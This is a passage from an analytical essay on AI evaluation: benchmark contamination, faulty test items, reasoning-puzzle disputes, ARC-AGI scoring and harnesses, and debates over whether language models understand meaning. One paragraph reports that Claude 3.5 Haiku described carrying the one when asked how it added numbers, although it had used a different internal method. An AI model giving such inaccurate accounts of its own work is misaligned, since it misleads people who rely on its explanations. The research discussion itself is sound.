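The perfect scores after retraining could mean that BERT had memorized the sentence patterns. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some patterns out of the retraining. On one of these, sentences such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", BERT improved from 18 to 84 percent. On passive sentences like the one about the actor and the judge, it stayed at zero. So BERT had learned something more general than the patterns, though much less than the rule of English grammar. The experiment supports the claim that many scores of 2019 exaggerated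 what the programs could do, and suggests that the training data was the main cause.

### Centaur without its instructions

A similar dispute arose over a language model that predicts human behavior. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model of the same name, made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025), Centaur predicted people's choices better than every model built for a single task. Its creators at first called it the first true unified model of human cognition, but softened the claim when *Nature* published the work in July 2025.

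Researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur needed to understand the experiments in order to predict the choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes their three changes to the text that Centaur received:

- They removed the instructions and kept only the description of what the participant did.
- They removed that description too, which left only the symbols for the choices, such as "J".
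- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J".

With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks in the study. With only the symbols left, it did better on two of the four. If it had followed the instruction to answer "J", its predictions would have been far from what people chose. But it did best with the original text, so it made some use of the instructions.

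The Zhejiang group suspected that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. Using such patterns is not exactly cheating, because a person's earlier choices are good evidence about the next one and Centaur was trained only to predict. The results are a stronger objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) traces the idea that it is such a theory to the assumption that a model that reproduces human behavior probably shares some of the mechanisms behind it. Pirolli argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior that leaves cognition out.

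### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, which can let the system do well by remembering them. Mitchell's example is GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming ability, had both contamination and faulty questions. Each of its 500 problems gives the AI system a bug report and the code of a real open-source project, and the system has to change the code so that a set of automated tests passes. The test is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid programmers to check the problems in 2024.

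In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and withdrew its support for the benchmark, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Its auditors found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. They also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem never mentions.

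Those 82 problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer could lose many points for not knowing the missing names, while a model that had memorized the original solutions would not. As scores approached the top, the remaining differences between models therefore depended more on memorization and luck.

Faulty questions can also make a system look worse than it is. FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025 the best program solved about 5 percent of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected set. According to QbitAI's *The last high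 wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), it then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The corrections explain little of that rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the program was wrongly denied credit on all of them, its score of 5 percent would mean it solved 5 of every 58 sound problems, or about 9 percent. A better reason for caution is that OpenAI had financed FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, although it had agreed not to train on them.

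### Changing the numbers in a word problem

A researcher can change a benchmark's questions slightly and see whether the score drops, instead of searching for leaked questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, did this in *GSM-Symbolic* with GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models.

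Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than the middle of their range of scores on the new versions, though for some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested, as one explanation, that some of the original problems had ended up in the models' training data. But the 21 results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 original problems, which may have been a little easier than the average new version.

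They also noted that a model's score varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 points for one Google model, and took this as evidence that models only imitate reasoning. But a solver with a one-in-five chance of getting each question wrong would produce scores ranging over roughly 18 points across 50 tests of 100 questions each. The variation shows that the models were unreliable, but not whether they reasoned carelessly or only imitated reasoning.

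Scores fell further as problems got longer, and each added condition caused a larger drop than the last. One template asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, for a total of $24. The hardest also takes 25 percent off bills over $10, which brings the price to $18.

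One experiment added irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this kind, the small model Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65 percent, and stronger models' scores also fell a lot. For several models, seeing eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant detail didn't help.

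In school math problems almost every number matters, so a model trained on them would learn to use every number it finds. This is the same type of shortcut as relying on the word "not". The results are evidence that the models of 2024 often relied on such shortcuts. They don't establish Mirzadeh and colleagues' broader hypothesis that language models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", since a model that could reason, but poorly, would make many of the same mistakes.

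### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

By 2025 companies were selling reasoning models, language models trained to write out long working before they answer. Another group at Apple, including some of the same people, tested them in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, and GPS had been able to solve simple versions of it. The player must move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

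The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 25 attempts for each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain size, accuracy for both fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, reasoning models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Models failed at about the same size even when the question included the solution method and they only had to carry it out.

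Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Unusually, Lawsen credits a language model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections.

The most damaging criticism concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to such cases as failures. In a revised version, they kept only cases with fewer than six pairs and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

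Lawsen also argued that the answers to large Hanoi puzzles were too long to print. At about ten pieces of text per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 pieces, more than the limit of 64,000. But 8 disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen attributed the failures on smaller puzzles to models deciding to stop, and cited outputs in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That doesn't fit the 8-disk results, where the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, well before the models ran out of room. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a limit that no answer reached, and also found that length was not the main cause.

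Lawsen's third objection was that the test measured typing. He asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but said he had run too few trials to be sure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the program is a standard one that was probably in the training data. They compared the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Both sides have a point, because knowing a method and carrying it out a thousand times without a mistake are different abilities. People are also worse at the second, which is why they write programs to do it.

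A sudden collapse doesn't by itself require an explanation in terms of reasoning. If a solver makes each move correctly with a fixed probability, its chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself once for each move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

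The solver in the third column would seem to understand the puzzle with 5 disks but not with 8, though it had not changed. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next piece of text, and its accuracy still collapsed. Choosing this way removes randomness but not errors. Their better counterexample is that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which a fixed error rate would not predict.

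Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep the Hanoi answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks, so the original finding held. On the river puzzle, however, Gemini solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with the three-pair case that the earlier models had failed. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

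The Apple study found that early reasoning models were weak at carrying out long procedures without help. It was wrong to treat the river puzzle as a general limit, since a model from the same year solved it. The weakness also matters less when something checks the steps. Alpöge and Claude's proof, at 17 million lines, is far longer than any Hanoi solution in the study, and Lean would have rejected it if a step had been faulty.

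### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought that most benchmarks measured the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in chess, one after 50 hours and the other after 5,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The comparison has to account for what each knew at the start, how much they practiced, how wide a range of tasks they can learn and how far those tasks differ from what they practiced. Enough training data can therefore make a system skilled at a task without making it intelligent.

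*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to learning efficiency alone, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, consists of puzzles with colored grids. Each shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle from the public training set, a 3-by-3 grid becomes a 9-by-9 grid:

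```
Before     After

. # #      . . . . # # . # #
# # #      . . . # # # # # #
. # #      . . . . # # . # #
           . # # . # # . # #
           # # # # # # # # #
           . # # . # # . # #
           . . . . # # . # #
           . . . # # # # # #
           . . . . # # . # #
```

The rule is to replace every colored square with a copy of the whole small grid, and every black square with a black block. Most people see the rule quickly, and knowing facts or words doesn't help. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a program can't look up the answer.

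ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the history up to the third version of the test. (Chollet helped found the organization.) The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people needed about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. These were the leading results:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations | about 20% |
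| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest result, by a network that trained further on each puzzle's examples | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner, from NVIDIA | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
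| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The contest entries had to run on limited hardware, so they are not directly comparable with the commercial models. Accuracy also doesn't measure efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

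The foundation suspects that some later scores on the first two versions overstate what the models can do on unfamiliar puzzles. It tested Gemini 3 with a question that contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the public ARC files do. The official test puzzles were private, so this is not evidence that their answers had leaked. The foundation worries that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A company could have a model invent and solve new puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a checking program accepts. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that kind would be new to the model.

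### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation tested every game on ten people and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so the claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games doesn't mean that each person can.

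The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with a person. If a typical successful tester finishes a level in h moves and the system takes a, the level is worth

S = (h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 percent of the points, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. The foundation stops a run that uses more than five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. If people need 10 moves for each level and a system finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40, it gets

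(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 11 percent

The best score in March was 0.5 percent, about what a system would get if it finished only the easy first level of each game and took three or four times as many moves as a person. Astra scored 62.7 percent, which a system would get if it finished every level of every game with about 26 percent more moves than a person, though Astra may instead have done better on some levels and failed others.

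The same model produced that score and one of 99.9 percent on the same day, according to the foundation's announcement *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because the foundation used different harnesses, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9 percent with one that includes OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can take into account at one time.

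Memory is a serious problem in these games. One screen has 4,096 cells, so 100 screens have more than 400,000, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text. It therefore can't keep every screen and conclusion. A model that loses its notes on how a game works has to rediscover the rules, and each extra move lowers its score. This probably explains much of the 37-point gap.

The foundation had reason to be wary of harnesses. In an early trial on a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers had built while looking at a few of the public games. On another game it scored 0 percent either way. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games, so its designers had done part of the thinking. A general way of managing memory is different because it would help with any long task.

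The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), is therefore only half right. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but if the harness used for the higher score contains no hints about the games, 99.9 percent is a better measure of what a machine can now do.

### When is a new test a moved goalpost?

Critics can have good or bad reasons for replacing a benchmark once programs do well on it. Niven and Kao had a good one, because they showed by experiment that the original test was flawed. Their mirrored questions required the same kind of understanding, so a program that really followed the arguments would have scored just as well on them. The corrections to FrontierMath also repaired a test without making it harder for a system that had the ability being tested.

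ARC-AGI-3 is harder than the earlier versions because it tests abilities they did not, such as exploring and working out a goal. A low score on it therefore can't show that success on ARC-AGI-1 was fake. To find that out, researchers would need new private puzzles of the original kind that differ more from the public ones. The foundation still treats the results on the first two versions as evidence that reasoning models had gained a real but limited ability to handle new problems.

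The foundation says it aims to measure the gap that remains between AI and people, which it calls a moving target. It therefore chooses tasks that people can do and current systems can't, so AI scores on each new version start near zero however much progress there has been. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Either score quoted alone could mislead readers about how much the field has advanced.

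The false-gains claim is right about many individual scores, but it explains the whole sequence poorly, because each benchmark would need its own shortcut or leak. The cue words of 2019 can't have helped with FrontierMath, and neither shortcuts nor leaked answers could have helped much with games whose rules the model had to discover.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different doubt, that ARC may measure a talent for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. If so, Astra's score can't prove general intelligence, and the 0.5 percent score in March couldn't prove its absence. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a few dozen games can't establish that ability.

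## Whether language models understand what they say, 2020–2026

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are evidence of how well it learns unfamiliar games, but they help little in deciding whether a language model understands the words it prints. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, argued that models such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 could not understand language, whatever their test scores.

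### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

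The octopus handles small talk easily. But when A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. It can only send something B used to type in similar-looking exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A finds this meaningful because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. When an angry bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the only things she has, a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help her. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

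The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent. In symbols it is a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where each pair joins an expression e to an intent i that it can express. To understand e is to work out i.
3. A language model trains only on forms. It sees the sentence "Open the window!" but never the wish for fresh air that goes with it.
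4. So its training doesn't contain enough information for it to learn M.

Searle had accepted that a program might answer perfectly and still understand nothing. Bender and Koller predicted that a system of this kind would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so part of their claim can be checked against evidence.

### Objections to the octopus

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that the definition in step 2 rules out understanding in any system that handles only form. Other definitions give other answers. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model that has only read about Venus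 has no access to the planet, but it could learn how the two phrases differ.

The octopus also had much less to work with than a real model. It overheard two people chatting, while a language model trains on books that explain ropes, bears and catapults. In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any sample inputs and outputs. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. But real collections of code contain many comments and tests that state what a program should print. By their definition, a line that adds 2 and 3, followed by the comment "gives 5", is a small sample of meaning.

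Text may also preserve more of the world's structure than the octopus story suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words can be mapped onto those a vision model uses to represent pictures, closely enough to retrieve the right picture from a word. If making the map requires matched pairs of words and pictures, the octopus would still need to see a few of the things it had read about, but not all of them.

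The argument also covers fewer systems than its fame suggests. Bender and Koller use "language model" for a system trained only to predict text, and they thought such models might become parts of a fuller solution. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that their argument supports no strong prediction about models that also train on labels or images. The main commercial models now train on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers and on the outcomes of tasks. A rating carries some information about what the user wanted, and a failed test shows that a program did not do what its author intended. The octopus story does not show how much of M a model could recover from such evidence.

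Unlike earlier models, current chatbots answer the plea for help with the bear sensibly. A defender of the argument can reply that these chatbots no longer learn from form alone. But GPT-3 did, and it correctly identified what most of the pronouns in the Winograd schemas referred to.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender's next paper on the subject, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), was written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of it concerns the problems with ever larger models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in unexamined training text. One passage describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

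The phrase combines two claims. The first, that a model picks its words by probability, is true. The second, that the choice depends only on the probabilities of word combinations, is a hypothesis about how the network works internally, and it doesn't follow from the first.

In her January 2026 article calling "artificial intelligence" a marketing label, Bender extends the criticism from meaning to generality. She distinguishes systems that work on data they have not seen, algorithms that suit many kinds of data, and programs that learn as flexibly as a person. She thinks researchers have moved from the first two to the third by treating a huge dataset or a long list of subtasks as proof of generality, and have then claimed "understanding" without support. She also writes that the systems people call AI are separate and purpose-built. That is true of programs that predict protein shapes or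 play Go, but it poorly describes a single language model that writes code, interprets pictures and explores games it has never seen.

### Looking inside the networks

A network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence might learn just which items tend to follow which, or it might build an internal model of whatever produced the sequence. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with Othello, a board game in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own.

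In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on millions of lists of legal Othello moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", without giving it a board or the rules. It then produced a legal move about 99.99 percent of the time. To find out how, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes got fewer than 2 percent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 percent for probes on a network with random weights.

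A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li's group also changed the activity of the network's units until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite color. The network's predictions then largely matched the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. The following year, Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, which is easier to read and alter than black or white.

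This is strong evidence that a network trained only on sequences can learn a model of the process that produces them, and that it uses the model. For this network, the parrot hypothesis is false. The result doesn't show that the network understands Othello in Bender and Koller's sense, since nothing connects its 64 squares to a physical board. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the moves determine the position exactly. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It nearly always proposed a possible turn, but the street map implied by its answers included many streets that don't exist, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced detours.

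In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that they could label by looking at the texts that triggered them. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that was merely repeating a memorized sentence would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

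The researchers chose the label "Texas" themselves, and it is the sort of name McDermott had warned against in 1976. The intervention meets his objection about as well as anything could, because replacing the pattern changed the answer in the way one would expect if the label were accurate.

Anthropic's results on arithmetic are less flattering. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the size of the total and another that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. That method works, but the model hadn't used it. People had been no more reliable when explaining how they tell an "8" from a "B".

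The researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the substitute captured only part of what the model did. Their examples are cases where the method worked, so they show that some answers involve intermediate steps about states and capitals, but not that most do.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that explains a concept correctly can also use it. In the opening example, GPT-4o clearly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then, when asked, recognizes that it doesn't.

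Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Suppose that anyone who thinks about haiku holds one of three beliefs: that the lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, that they have 5, 8 and 5, or that any three lines will do. If they are all shown a poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables, only people with the first belief, which is correct, will reject it, so this one question identifies who understands. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of questions that does this a keystone.

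A language model might reject that poem and then accept one with 4, 7 and 5 syllables. None of the three beliefs would produce both answers. The model has passed the test without having the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages. An interpretation f labels every possible example valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if its f matches f* on the whole keystone but differs elsewhere. A human exam isn't a valid test of models if they can fail in ways people don't.

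For the experiment they took the definition of a concept as its keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, to write one under certain constraints, and to edit one so that it did or didn't fit. Separately, they had models produce an example and then judge whether it was one:

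| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The paper reports larger numbers for classification and self-disagreement, 0.55 and 0.22 overall, because it doubles the error so that 1 corresponds to random guessing. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, fairly objects that the doubling makes the results look worse. But the post also halves the figures for writing and editing, which the paper had not doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.

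The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a definition is not a keystone for people either, and the study didn't give people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer these objections. When they required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, models did only modestly better on further questions. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But without human results, they can't say how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in machines.

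The theory is also weak because it treats an interpretation as a fixed rule that always gives the same answer. A single careless mistake, such as a tired poet accepting the 4-7-5 poem, therefore makes f differ from f*. The column on self-disagreement is better evidence of confusion than the others, and the models differed widely on it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, almost never contradicted its own example, though it got half of the editing tasks wrong.

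*CORE* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. GPT-4o could usually recite the definition of the concept behind an exercise it had just got wrong. *CORE* looked only at failed exercises, however, so the result shows that knowing a definition doesn't guarantee success, but not how often that knowledge fails to help.

### Melanie Mitchell's tests

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who had doubted that a larger Watson would be humanlike, has argued since 2021 for a position that tests can settle. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, listed four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI:

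- Treating success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence, which is Dreyfus's first-step fallacy.
- Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. A game of charades takes acting and a sense of what others are thinking, and in 2021 it was far beyond any program that could play Go.
- Using what McDermott called wishful mnemonics, in the names of tests as well as programs. A program that beats people on a "Reading Comprehension Dataset" has not thereby shown that it comprehends what it reads.
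- Supposing that intelligence is all in the brain, and that a machine could have it without anything like a body.

These are reasons to distrust forecasts, but they don't prove that a given system lacks understanding. She thought the systems did not understand their data, "at least not in the human sense", because their mistakes were so unlike people's.

At a scientific meeting in Denver in 2024, Melanie Mitchell described the core of understanding as "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation", according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. She and Martha Lewis of the University of Bristol had tested this with letter puzzles. If "abcd" becomes "abce", what does "ijkl" become? People and GPT models both answer "ijkm". The researchers then changed the alphabet, for instance by swapping "b" and "u", so that "t" comes just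 before "b" and "qrst" should become "qrsb". People still did well, but the scores of all the GPT models fell.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that these puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly. GPT-4 solved the puzzles about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting. If Webb and his colleagues are right, the models could draw the analogies but couldn't count well enough to solve the puzzles. Under Mitchell's definition, that is still a failure, because a system that needs the right tool for each new situation isn't reliable. The two sides disagree more about how much help a system may have than about the results.

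Her later work examines more than whether a model's answer is right. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) had three reasoning models solve ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles in the style of ARC, and state the rule they had used. The models sometimes produced the correct grid but gave a rule based on an accidental feature of the examples, and sometimes gave the right rule but failed to carry it out. A score on the grids alone can therefore overstate or understate what a model has grasped.

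Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, then applied the Potemkin idea to ARC-AGI-1. It is the nearest thing to a retest on newer models, though it uses grid rules instead of sonnets and game theory. For each of 400 public puzzles, a model had to do five things besides solving it:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
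- repair a faulty pair
- work backward from an output grid to a possible input

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6 percent of the puzzles but completed all five extra tasks on only 37.6 percent. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, solved the fewest puzzles, 63.4 percent, but completed all five tasks on 38.6 percent. On 50 new, unpublished puzzles, no model completed all five tasks on more than 8 percent.

The researchers say that part of the drop is arithmetic. Errors compound, as they do over the moves of a Hanoi puzzle, so a model that gets each of five unrelated tasks right 85 percent of the time will get all five right only 44 percent of the time. As further evidence that models contradict themselves, the researchers report that when a model wrote a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21 percent of the time. This figure adds little, because a wrong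 answer will almost always disagree with a correct program. It mainly rules out that the model was faithfully following a mistaken rule.

Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed all five tasks. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials when asked five different questions about a rule, and in 20.2 percent when asked one kind of question five times. Switching between uses of a rule therefore caused some of the failures, but most came from ordinary unreliability. The models ran mostly at low reasoning settings, and there was no full comparison with people.

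*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) found the same unreliability in models that anyone can download. The share of puzzles counted as solved fell steadily as the researchers required more correct answers for each rule. The share would have barely changed if a model either had a rule or lacked it.

By August 2026 Mitchell was calling AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by nonhuman means, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recommended studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, which don't rely on what the subjects say about themselves. As one warning, she cited Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading the questioner's posture. A psychologist discovered this by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know.

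Her standard has stayed much the same since 2021, but the term "alien intelligence" is a larger concession than any in the earlier paper. It raises the question of what kind of ability the machines have, as well as whether they fall short of people.

### The *Nature* commentary and Salvaggio's reply

In February 2026 a commentary in *Nature* declared that artificial general intelligence already existed. Salvaggio quotes its definition of general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities". Breadth covers mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance in each. The commentary judged the models by the standard people apply to one another, without requiring perfection or superhuman ability. This is functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what it does.

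Judging machines as we judge people assumes that their abilities go together as ours do. When a person passes the bar exam, we infer that they can handle a simple contract, because people who know that much law nearly always can. Mancoridis and colleagues had denied eight months earlier that models' abilities go together in this way, and their table, despite its faults, is evidence that those of the 2025 models did not. The commentary's claim about breadth could still be right, but the inference from exam results to depth is harder to defend.

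Salvaggio argued mainly on grounds other than errors. Besides his charge of circularity, he proposed replacing "knows" with "behaves as if it knows". He thinks the difference hardly matters for work such as coding, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. But he thinks it matters a great deal for other work. A model can write consoling words for a lonely person but can't provide company, and it can write about police brutality without ever having been hit with a baton.

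Only some of these claims can be tested. His claim that current systems don't even behave as if they know the law, because they don't value truth as a lawyer must, could be checked against their legal work. But no legal work could be evidence against his description of intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible. He also writes that a model's power lies in language itself, and that its ideas can never be more than rearranged sentences. The Othello network and the Texas experiment are evidence against this, at least as a description of what happens inside the model.

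### What each side would accept as evidence

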